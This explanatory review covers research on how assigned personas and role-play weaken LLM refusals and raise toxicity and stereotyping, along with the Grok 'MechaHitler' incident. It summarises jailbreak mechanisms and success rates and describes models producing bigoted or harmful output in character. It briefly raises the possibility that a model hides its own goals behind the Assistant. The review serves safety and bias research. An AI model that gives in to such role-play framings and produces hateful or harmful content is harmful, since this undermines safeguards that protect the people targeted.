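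$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the average score of the whole model below $\gamma + \epsilon$. With $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a prior of 0.001 gives a length of 2.1 sentences, and a prior of 0.000001 gives 3.5. Making the bigot a thousand times rarer costs the attacker between one and two more sentences.

A protective system prompt doesn't change the conclusion, but the attacker needs more text, in proportion to the length of that prompt. Refusals also help the defender. If a user asks directly for a racist remark and the model declines, the refusal joins the text so far as evidence for the well-behaved component, and the user then has to outweigh that evidence.

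Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the Llama 2 13B chat model to behave disagreeably and used it as a stand-in. They had the copy write text and gave more and more of it to the original chat model. The original's predictions moved towards the copy's, and it began to behave disagreeably after about three sentences, which was close to the length they had estimated from the theory. The model's default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They repeated the test with statements against immigration.

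Across these behaviours, their estimates of $\log(1/\alpha)$ ranged from 18 to 30. That puts the prior between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, so a short prompt could bring out even a very rare speaker. The values are rough because they depend on how well the stand-in matches a real component of the model.

Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training may make a model easier to push into bad behaviour with hostile sentences. Their estimate of $\beta$, which measures how distinct bad behaviour is from good, was five times as large for the chat model as for its base version. If training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, each hostile sentence is stronger evidence for the bigoted component. As an invented example, suppose a base model has a bigoted prior $\alpha$ of 0.001 and a $\beta$ of 1. The bigoted and non-bigoted components reach about equal weight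 after $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta = 6.9$ sentences. If training cuts $\alpha$ to 0.000001 but raises $\beta$ to 5, they do so after only 2.8.

The experiment supports the theorem less strongly than the close match suggests. Language models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text, so a chat model might become more like the disagreeable copy even if it contained nothing resembling a set of separate speakers.

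### Where real models break the assumptions

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, so that part of the theory is safe to assume. The theory also makes a stronger assumption, that one component behaves badly after every possible prompt. Safety training could teach a model to object to a page of hateful text. There might then be no component that always behaves badly, and the theorem would not apply. Training may change what the speakers say as well as how probable they are.

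The theorem applies only to the next sentence, so it gives no guarantee about a whole conversation. Its prompts also differ from most role-play instructions. Wolf and colleagues draw them from the bad component, so they are sentences in the bigot's own voice, whereas a user who assigns a role usually describes the character from outside. Such a description can still be strong evidence that the character will speak next, because novels, plays and interviews often describe people just before quoting them. But the model has to have learned that connection, and the theorem doesn't establish how strong it is.

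A chat model's input also labels which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. The simple mixture treats the whole text as the work of one author, so a hateful message from the user is evidence that the reply will be hateful too. A model that has learned to distinguish the user from the assistant can treat that message as evidence only about the user.

Marks and colleagues describe a case that is hard to explain if training only changes how likely the model is to write as each speaker. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a numbered set of instructions for making a biological weapon, without chat formatting. An author who has written the first step will almost certainly write the second, but the model changed the subject every time. For this material, training seems to have affected the model's writing in general, not just its choice of character. The researchers report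 such strong resistance only for certain kinds of extremely harmful content, so it may not extend to hateful remarks.

### An axis between the Assistant and other characters

If post-training selects one character from many, it should leave some trace inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that trace in three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their study is not independent of *The Persona Selection Model*, because Jack Lindsey is an author of both.

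The researchers listed 275 roles, ranging from lawyer and gamer to ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the answers that didn't play it. They then averaged the residual stream over the remaining answers, separately for full and partial performances, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors for each model.

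The researchers then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading direction had characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, were only 0.03 from the professional end on a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On each of the next nine directions, they were at least 0.27 from either end.

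Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis itself by a simpler calculation, the same subtraction of averages that Arditi and colleagues used to find a direction for refusal:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{ordinary answers}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{role-played answers}}).$$

In the middle layer of each model, this vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading direction from the first method. Projecting any answer onto $v$ measures how close the model is to its usual character.

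### The axis before post-training

The researchers repeated the analysis on the public base version of Gemma 2 27B, using answers that the chat version had generated. The base model's three leading directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. The base model evidently distinguishes these characters when it processes their answers, but this alone doesn't show that it uses the same directions when it generates text.

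In a second test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the residual streams of the base versions, which then completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer about a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to draw largely on kinds of people learned in pretraining, with the idea of being an AI added later.

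### What steering does to role-play

To test whether the axis affects role-play, the researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Chat models usually take on these roles while still describing themselves as AI. When steered away from the Assistant, all three models more often claimed to be someone else. Asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and its developer's, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a programmer with over a decade of experience. Qwen tended to invent human lives, while Gemma tended to claim nonhuman identities. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, so moving far from the Assistant does not necessarily produce a villain.

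Lu and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question, taken from an existing set of jailbreaks that covers 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the role, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it. Steering the models towards the Assistant lowered the rate substantially, and steering them away raised it slightly.

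In one of their examples, Llama was told to play an author who argues for the subjugation of women, and was asked how to design institutions around women's limitations. It recommended confining women to advisory roles in politics, if they took part at all. When the researchers steered it towards the Assistant, it instead suggested examining the biases and stereotypes that affect decisions. The steered models mostly still answered the questions but gave harmless answers, and refusals rose only slightly, in some of the models.

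In another experiment, the model first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then got a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Answers close to the Assistant were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Distance from the Assistant accounts for only roughly a sixth to a quarter of the variation, and the kind of character also matters. Demons gave more harmful answers than angels, although both were about equally far from the Assistant.

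### A loose tie to the default character

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model into the Assistant's region but only loosely ties it there. Their strongest evidence is that models left the region without anyone attempting a jailbreak. They had three newer models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed near the Assistant during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when the simulated user talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature.

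A model can also move back toward the Assistant. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked for a series of ordinary explanations, and Qwen's internal state gradually returned to the Assistant's normal range. At that point, it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated attempts. The mixture of speakers explains this well, because patient explanations are the sort of text an assistant writes, so they are evidence for the Assistant.

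Another of their results fits the mixture less well. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than its previous position. In a simple mixture, all the earlier text would keep its full weight as evidence. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, since the messages in a conversation are usually about the same things.

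All three models have between 27 and 70 billion parameters, and none used written reasoning. Lu and colleagues note that none was a frontier model, so a commercial chatbot may keep to its default character more reliably. A single straight line also probably doesn't capture everything that distinguishes the Assistant.

### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they discuss behaviour that does not look like any character's. Models that can handle advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that 3 + 5 is 8, began its answer by denying this, and then corrected itself. Some strings of apparent gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, although they would not persuade any plausible assistant character.

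Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the model playing its character badly. An author may write a character who gets a fact wrong because the author doesn't know it either. They compare the gibberish to what an author might write when drunk, with the model still writing as the Assistant but doing it badly. This explanation could be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any behaviour that suits no character can be explained as a failed attempt to play one.

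A different problem comes from an experiment in which researchers wrote a message in the user's voice, saying that a coin toss would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours and a harmful one it dislikes. They then let the model complete the user's sentence. In one version of the experiment, it gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the favoured task and 1% to the other. The base version of the model gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user.

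Researchers have also found features that exist only in post-trained models. These made up less than 1% of the features in one study, but many relate to behaviour specific to chatbots, including refusal. Marks and colleagues consider several views of the model that could fit such findings. The model might be a neutral simulator, or a simulator whose output passes through something like a content filter. It might also contain a simple mechanism that chooses which character to use. At the extreme, it might have its own goals and use the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues do not think the present evidence shows which of these views is right.

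### A new speaker or an obedient assistant

Viewing safety training as a content filter gives a different explanation of role-play. Post-training teaches a chat model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. "Speak as this person" is an instruction, and the model may simply follow it when the two lessons conflict. The assistant would still be the one writing, much as a novelist writes a villain's lines, and the failure would be that it did not refuse.

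Some evidence favours this explanation. When Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction, models complied with harmful requests without being given a role, so a change of character is not necessary for harmful output. In the conversation with the insider-trading broker, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which keeps the model from moving too far from the Assistant. Qwen still played the broker but offered ethical alternatives or refused, so at least in this case, the model could take on a role without giving harmful answers.

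The persona account better explains cases where nobody gave an instruction. Base models continue hateful openings in kind, although they haven't been trained to obey. The model that learned old names for birds acted as if it were in the nineteenth century, although nobody told it to. An account based on following instructions needs a separate explanation for these cases, while the persona account explains them the same way it explains role-play, by the model's inference about who is speaking.

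The two accounts also predict different patterns of bigotry. If a role changes who the model speaks as, the model should show traits that the instruction didn't mention. A model told to speak as a sheriff from the segregated South should show prejudice even when the user asks only about fishing, and a model told to play a kindly nurse should not. Giving the model a few pages of the sheriff's diary should have much the same effect as telling it to play him. If role-play mainly overrides the model's refusals, a firm order to ignore the rules should work about as well as a character does, and prejudice should appear mostly when the user's request calls for it.

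Both accounts could explain the demons in Lu and colleagues' experiment. A model that simulates a demon will give harmful advice, but so will an obedient assistant that tries to play the part accurately. A better test would use a role whose description gives no reason for contempt, such as an ordinary member of a particular profession or nationality. Insults from that character would be hard to explain as obedience, because the user never asked for them.

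Both mechanisms may work together. A chat model has to follow the instruction to begin playing the role, and its answers may then draw on what it learned in pretraining about people like the character. If so, training that restored refusal could stop the most obvious abuse, but the character's milder prejudices could still shape answers that the model wouldn't refuse to give.

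## Toxicity and stereotyping measured under assigned personas

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of how playing a role changes a chatbot's language. They used the system prompt to have gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023, write in the style and vocabulary of 90 personas, and collected just over half a million outputs.

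### Ninety personas for ChatGPT

Of the 90 personas, 69 were historical figures, including dictators, journalists and athletes. Twelve were ordinary names with a country attached, such as Yumi from Japan. The other nine were bare descriptions, such as "a good person" or "a nasty person".

The researchers gave each persona two tasks. The first was to say something about each of 123 targets, including countries, religions, races, professions and activities such as walking. They collected five answers for each pairing of persona and target, and kept the highest Perspective score among the five. The second task was to continue 2,000 sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, once each.

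Deshpande and colleagues also measured how often the model answered at all when a request invited abuse. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of a few standard phrases, such as an opening apology or a mention of being a language model.

| Persona | Toxicity of remarks about targets | Probability of responding | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
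| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

### Answering more often and answering more abusively

The best-known result of the study is that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic. The probability of responding rose even more steeply, from 0.13 with no persona to 0.96 for "a bad person". A user's chance of getting a hateful answer depends on both changes:

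$$P(\text{hateful answer}) = P(\text{responds}) \times P(\text{hateful} \mid \text{responds}).$$

Suppose 5% of the default model's answers to such requests are hateful. At a response rate of 0.13, the user gets a hateful answer to 0.65% of requests. If a role raises only the response rate, to 0.96, that figure rises to 4.8%. If the role also makes half of the answers hateful, the figure rises to 48%.

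Some personas made the model respond much more often with only a small rise in toxicity. When playing businesspeople, the model responded four times as often as it did by default, but its toxicity was only 0.15, compared with 0.11. As "a normal person", it responded nearly three times as often, with a toxicity of 0.14. A harmless role was enough to weaken refusal, but the language became very abusive only when the character was unpleasant. This fits the suggestion that a model first follows the instruction to play a part and then draws on what it has learned about people like the character.

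The two measurements are not fully independent, however. The toxicity score is the highest among the answers the model gave, so a persona that answers all five times has more chances of a high score than one that answers once. The list of refusal phrases may also miss refusals in a character's own words. Deshpande and colleagues checked 200 responses by hand and found no missed refusals, but some answers were close to refusals. As John F. Kennedy, the model responded to one request with a short speech about overcoming hardship and finding joy, which scored 0.02 for toxicity.

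### How the design affects the numbers

Most of the main results come from prompts that asked for something bad about the target. When the researchers varied the wording, the average toxicity score was 0.28 for these prompts, 0.32 for prompts that openly asked for something toxic, and 0.17 for prompts that asked the persona to say anything at all. More than 8% of responses to this last type still scored above 0.5, so users could get abuse without asking for it, though much less often than in the main results.

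Keeping the worst of five answers also raises the scores. If a persona's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, a typical answer would score 0.20, but the expected maximum of five would be

$$\frac{5}{6} \times 0.4 \approx 0.33.$$

The continuation task avoids both problems, because it used one sample and did not ask for anything bad. Dictators scored 0.16 on it, less than twice the default of 0.09, while "a bad person" still scored 0.42, more than four times the default. The effect of playing an openly malicious character is therefore solid, but the effect of playing a dictator depends heavily on the task.

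All the scores come from Perspective, which is biased against African American English. That bias matters more than usual here because the model is told to copy a person's vocabulary, which could lead it to write in dialect for personas such as Muhammad Ali.

Some of the abuse did not target a social group. When assigned the persona of the commentator Andrew Breitbart, the model produced a rant against walking that scored 0.64 for toxicity. Remarks about professions scored higher on average (0.30) than remarks about races (0.22).

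### Playing a bigot and being biased

An accurate portrayal of Hitler would be intolerant, so the dictators' score of 0.40 is weak evidence of prejudice in the model. An unprejudiced novelist who followed the same instruction might score as high. Deshpande and colleagues found a pattern that fits faithful portrayal. They had an older OpenAI model estimate how "bad" each persona was, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the personas' toxicity, accounting for about half of its variation.

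Hateful text can still hurt the people who read it, whether or not it is a good portrayal. But to find bias in the model, researchers need to separate what the role calls for from what the model adds. One way is to split the toxicity of persona $p$ towards group $g$ into three parts:

$$T(p,g) = a_p + b_g + c_{pg}.$$

Here $a_p$ is the persona's general rudeness, $b_g$ is the hostility that group $g$ receives whatever the persona, and $c_{pg}$ is this persona's extra hostility toward that group. Suppose a nationalist who hates Norlanders scores 0.7 when speaking about them and 0.3 when speaking about Sudlanders. A footballer scores 0.4 and 0.3, and a teacher 0.2 and 0.1. The nationalist's gap of 0.4 may come from playing the role accurately. But the footballer and the teacher each show a gap of 0.1 that nothing in their roles explains, so it probably comes from the model.

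Deshpande and colleagues found that toxicity, averaged over all their personas, differed by the group being discussed. Remarks about bisexual and asexual people were more toxic than remarks about heterosexual people. The average toxicity score from the Perspective classifier was 0.10 for remarks about Africans and 0.29 for remarks about Northern Europeans. Perspective's errors are unlikely to have created this racial gap, because it tends to score mentions of Black people too high. Because these differences are averaged over many personas, they are better evidence of unequal treatment than any single persona's toxic remarks.

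The racial gap is the reverse of the pattern in most online abuse, so it does not seem to be simply copied from web text. Deshpande and colleagues suggest it is a by-product of human feedback, which may have covered some groups better than others. If so, the low score for Africans reflects stronger suppression, and the model may still have hostile associations with them.

Averaging across personas works only if their biases cancel out, and in this list they may not. The list includes Mao Zedong, Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein, and the dictator personas' remarks were most toxic about former colonial powers. A list with more segregationists might have produced a different racial gap. A fairer comparison would use only personas with no known views on the groups.

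The twelve ordinary names come closest to that. As Amit from India, the model called the people of another country uncultured and ignorant, in an answer that scored 0.72 for toxicity. The name doesn't imply such contempt. But the prompts in the main experiments asked for something bad, so the model could also have been following instructions, and a few published examples don't show how often this happened.

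### When the character is the stereotype

A model playing a character from a particular group may also show prejudice by acting out a stereotype of that group, without insulting it. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Bias Runs Deep* by having ChatGPT answer exam questions in character.

The researchers used 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and 24 sets of questions on subjects from mathematics and programming to law and ethics. They assigned each persona with three differently worded instructions, ran each version three times, and averaged the nine results. They compared these personas with one described simply as a human, which did about as well as the model with no persona.

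The June 2023 version of ChatGPT scored on average 33% lower when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied person, with significant differences on 23 of the 24 sets. When playing a religious person, it scored over 35% lower than when playing a human, and its accuracy in college chemistry fell by 69%. Playing a man, a woman or a Caucasian person produced no significant overall drop.

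Accurate portrayal is a poor excuse for bias against disabled personas. A dictator may really have hated a group, but a physical disability does not stop anybody from doing algebra, so an accurate portrayal would leave the score unchanged. When asked directly, ChatGPT denied that disability affects mathematical ability, but in character it sometimes declined to answer and gave the disability as the reason. Word and decision tests found the same split between explicit and implicit bias without any role-play.

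Such refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's. They are easy to notice, but the model also reasoned worse when it did answer. When Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions both had answered, the model still scored 39% lower in college mathematics as a Donald Trump supporter than as a Barack Obama supporter. These errors are harder to notice because nothing in a wrong answer shows the user that the persona caused it.

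The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because they required the model to stay within the persona's knowledge and abilities. Their wording also affected the results. The disabled persona's average drop was 53% under one of the three instructions, compared with 40% across all three. But the human persona showed no drop under the same instructions, so the assumption that disabled or religious people know less must have come from the model.

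Gupta and colleagues tried to remove the bias by telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as anyone else. None of these instructions helped much, and the last one made one gap larger. Describing the persona as a disabled historian for history questions, or a disabled lawyer for legal ones, reduced the bias, but this works only when the developer knows the subject in advance. One possible explanation is that text introducing somebody only as disabled is usually about the disability, while text that also gives a profession is more likely to show expertise.

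The researchers also tested a later version of ChatGPT, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with bias in 42% of personas, against 80% to 100% for the others. But a persona counted as showing bias if its accuracy dropped significantly on just one of the 24 sets. If each comparison had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, an unaffected persona would fail this test with probability

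$$1 - 0.975^{24} \approx 0.46.$$

A stricter significance test would give fewer false positives. Still, the share of personas with any bias is a much weaker finding than the large drops for the disabled and religious personas, which appeared on most of the question sets.

### Refusals and toxicity in four Chinese models

The ChatGPT studies did not show whether the effects were specific to OpenAI's training. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) adapted Deshpande and colleagues' personas for Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan. The models played these personas while writing in Chinese about 240 social groups, and they wrote more than 1.4 million texts in total. The researchers again kept the highest toxicity score, this time from three attempts.

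Personas such as "a hateful person" made all four models more toxic than they were by default. Their effect on refusals varied.

| Model | Refusals with a negative persona | Toxicity with a negative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | Fell | Rose |
| Ernie 4.5 | Fell | Rose strongly |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rose | Rose strongly |
| Hunyuan | Rose | Rose slightly |

DeepSeek refused more often in character, but the answers it did give were much more toxic. Weaker refusal therefore cannot explain the whole effect of a persona, which must also change what the model writes when it does answer. This change depends on the character, since the persona "a good person" had almost no effect on toxicity in any of the models.

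Liu and colleagues report that one persona made Ernie more than 40 times as toxic. The ratio is this large partly because Ernie's default scores on harmless requests were close to zero. For example, adding 0.39 to a score of 0.01 multiplies it by 40, but adding 0.39 to a score of 0.10 multiplies it by less than 5. In Hunyuan, which refused most often, the ratios for even the worst personas were typically between 1 and 1.3.

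The models also treated target groups unequally. They refused more often when the target was a race, religion, disability or sexual orientation than when it was an age group or level of education. Toxicity was above average for physical appearance and sexual orientation, but in three of the models it was below average for ethnicity and disability. When DeepSeek played "a nasty person", its most toxic answer scored 0.92 and targeted younger sisters. These differences support the idea that safety training protects some groups more than others.

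Whether a model refused a request depended partly on chance. When Liu and colleagues repeated the same requests ten times, Qwen's refusal rate fell from about 30% to below 20%, and Ernie's from 20% to about 8%. Each attempt was a separate conversation, so earlier attempts could not have influenced later ones. The rates probably fell because the researchers' main analysis counted a request as refused only if the model refused every attempt. A model that refuses a given request 90% of the time will refuse it ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

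The study has its own weaknesses. Perspective may misjudge Chinese text, and the researchers trained their refusal detector only on Qwen's answers. Most of the characters were Western figures, so the results are weak evidence of how these models would play people from Chinese history.

### Personalities that lower toxicity

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, used descriptions of personality instead of named characters. (They are not the OpenAI team that found the "toxic persona" feature.) They told GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to behave like someone high or low in one of six traits from HEXACO, a framework in psychology. A person low in agreeableness is quarrelsome and unforgiving, and one low in honesty-humility flatters and manipulates others.

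The models continued 1,199 prompts from the hardest part of *RealToxicityPrompts*. They also answered 29,246 questions from BBQ, a test whose ambiguous questions ask which of two people did something without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that nobody can know. The bias score is

$$S = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(2 \times \frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1\right).$$

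If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, and 60% of its wrong answers follow the stereotype, its score is $0.1 \times (1.2 - 1) = 0.02$, or 2%. A score of 0% means no tendency, and 100% means every answer follows the stereotype.

| Model | Personality | Toxicity | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 0.132 | 1.55% |
| | Low agreeableness | 0.330 | 3.39% |
| | Low honesty-humility | 0.119 | 2.49% |
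| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| | Low agreeableness | 0.318 | 6.41% |
| | Low honesty-humility | 0.115 | 2.72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | None | 0.261 | −0.07% |
| | Low agreeableness | 0.367 | 1.85% |
| | Low honesty-humility | 0.181 | −0.39% |

Low agreeableness raised both toxicity and bias in every model, though the scores remained low on a scale that runs to 100%. A description of a quarrelsome person changed what the models assumed about strangers. The questions did not ask for insults or unkind answers, so obedience explains the added bias less easily than it would explain a rude remark.

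When assigned a personality low in honesty-humility, all three models became less toxic because they paid extravagant compliments, but GPT-4o mini and Llama gave more stereotyped answers. A developer who checked only toxicity scores would have judged this personality an improvement.

Assigning a personality lowered toxicity, compared with no personality, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and personality across the three models. High agreeableness cut it by more than half in every model. Role-play alone therefore doesn't make a model abusive. The agreeableness result fits the mixture of speakers, in which the prompt is evidence about who is speaking, so a description of a kind person should make hateful text less likely.

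### An expert role that made no significant difference

A neutral professional role may leave stereotypes roughly as they were. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost audited twelve models from OpenAI and Mistral, including GPT-5. They asked each model to invent varied people, with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, job and hobby, until they had 10,000 profiles from each model. They then measured how closely each identity went with each social attribute, using a statistic called Cramér's $V$:

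$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \times \min(k-1,\, r-1)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of profiles, $k$ and $r$ are the numbers of categories, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance. $V$ would be 0 if men and women had the same mix of jobs, and 1 if a model made every man an engineer and every woman a nurse. The researchers rescaled the results so that anything above 1 counts as a very strong association.

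Newer models did not consistently do better. The average $V$ across 16 pairs of attributes was 0.80 for GPT-3.5, 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for GPT-5. But $V$ ignores the direction of an association, so a model that made every woman an engineer and every man a nurse would also score 1. Some of GPT-5's score may come from attempts to avoid stereotypes. It gave 22% of its lesbian characters jobs in IT, compared with an average of 3.7% in OpenAI's earlier models.

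Cao and colleagues then told the models to write as an expert in user experience research. They found no statistically significant difference for any of the 16 pairs. An instruction to avoid stereotypes made no significant difference either.

The null result is ambiguous. The researchers describe their test as a check for a reduction in bias, and its p-value for the pair linking ethnicity with hobbies was 0.997. If the test looked only for reductions, a value that close to 1 suggests an increase. A test for change in either direction would have given 0.006 for that pair and less than 0.05 for two others. None of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for 16 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.003. The safest reading is that the role did not reduce bias and may have made a few associations slightly stronger.

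This study also measured something different from the others. The models listed invented people instead of speaking as one of them, and nothing in the task invited abuse. A researcher of this kind has no obvious reason to hold unusual views about any group, so the persona account would also predict little change. The result can't show what the same models would write when playing a bigot.

### Grok in July 2025

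Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, gave the best-known example of such a failure in a public product. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), an AFP report, adds that Grok suggested people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Grok also insulted politicians in other countries, and that Turkey blocked some of its content after remarks about President Erdogan.

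xAI traced the problem to an update that it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to the company's statement, which Engadget (2025) quotes, the update mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The company noticed bad replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. X deleted some of the posts and paused Grok's replies that evening.

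xAI says it looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and watching how the replies changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the part of the statement that lists the three instructions xAI blamed. Grok was told to be blunt and not worry about offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

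xAI apologised on 12 July. It said it had removed the outdated code and reorganised the system to prevent further abuse, and it published Grok's new system prompt. These changes were to the instructions and software around the model. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

That description is accurate if it means that the update did not change the weights. But none of the three instructions mentions Hitler or Jews, or assigns Grok a bigoted character. If xAI's account is right, the model could already write such posts, and the update removed a prompt-dependent suppression of them.

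The source of the particular content is less clear. Grok was replying to users' posts, and one of its instructions was to reflect their tone, so it may have copied hostility from the conversation. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that some users were deliberately steering it. The name "MechaHitler" seems to fit the persona account, in which the model takes on a character, but a model playing along with its users could also have used it.

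The behaviour appeared within hours of the update, which supports xAI's explanation. The more specific claim that these three instructions were responsible rests on the company's own experiments, and xAI had an interest in finding a cause it could delete. If removing an instruction stopped the offensive replies, this would show only that the instruction was necessary in that setting. Another model given the same three instructions might have been merely rude. To separate the effects of the instructions, the users and the model's weights, researchers would need to replay the same posts to several models, with and without each instruction, and count the offensive replies.

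## Why refusal weakens when a request is wrapped in a role

The faulty update to Grok changed only the text given to the model, yet its replies changed within hours. A role-play prompt similarly states its request openly but surrounds it with other text. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why surrounding text can defeat a refusal, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

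### Two reasons why safety training fails

Training rewards a chat model for predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A prompt creates competing objectives when it sets these against each other, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless instruction or writing something very improbable. Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand and be able to answer a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

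Suppose a user asks for a monologue by a prejudiced character in a play. Training normally rewards a model for following harmless instructions such as staying in character, and the plays it learned from rarely include a speech in which the character apologises and declines to go on. Both make the model more likely to write the monologue, and only safety training counteracts them. Safety training may be weak here because annotators have probably seen many plain requests for insults but few dramatic speeches, and they may disagree about whether a convincing villain's speech is a bad answer.

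The formula for the ideal result of preference training shows how the two reasons combine. Let $h$ be the extra reward for following the instruction, and $s$ the reward that the model loses by writing something harmful. The odds that it complies instead of refusing are

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})} \times e^{(h-s)/\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ again and the original model was equally likely to comply or refuse, a plain request with $h = 0.2$ and $s = 0.7$ has odds of compliance of $e^{-5}$, a probability of about 0.7%. A role that raises $h$ to 0.6 changes the odds to $e^{-1}$, or about 27%. A role that leaves $h$ alone but lowers $s$ to 0.3, because the reward model barely detects the harm, has the same effect. A role can also raise the fraction in front, which comes from the model before preference training. The rate of harmful answers therefore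 can't show which of these changes occurred.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 kinds of prompt on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests when the prompt included instructions that made an ordinary refusal hard to write, and to none when the researchers reversed those instructions. The two prompts had much the same form, so the difference supports the "competing objectives" explanation, in which a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse harmful requests.

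Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request in the role-play prompts, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless request in the same prompts, so it may have learned to refuse prompts in that format regardless of the request. Other methods still worked on it, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 methods got a harmful answer. Mismatched generalisation predicts this result when a developer trains against one kind of prompt at a time.

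Greater ability can make a model vulnerable in new ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with role-play requests more often than GPT-4 did, but it could not decode some encoded requests that GPT-4 understood and sometimes answered.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that models handled 100% of harmful requests safely, on average, when a short prompt stated them outright, but only 52% to 60% when the models had to piece the same requests together from fragments. These requests weren't role-play, but a role-play request can also be indirect, such as one that asks what a character thinks of the new neighbours without mentioning an insult.

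*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two reasons a prominent hypothesis and says the causes of particular failures are not well understood. Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of the commercial models they tested, so their evidence for the hypothesis is indirect.

### Role-play in four open models

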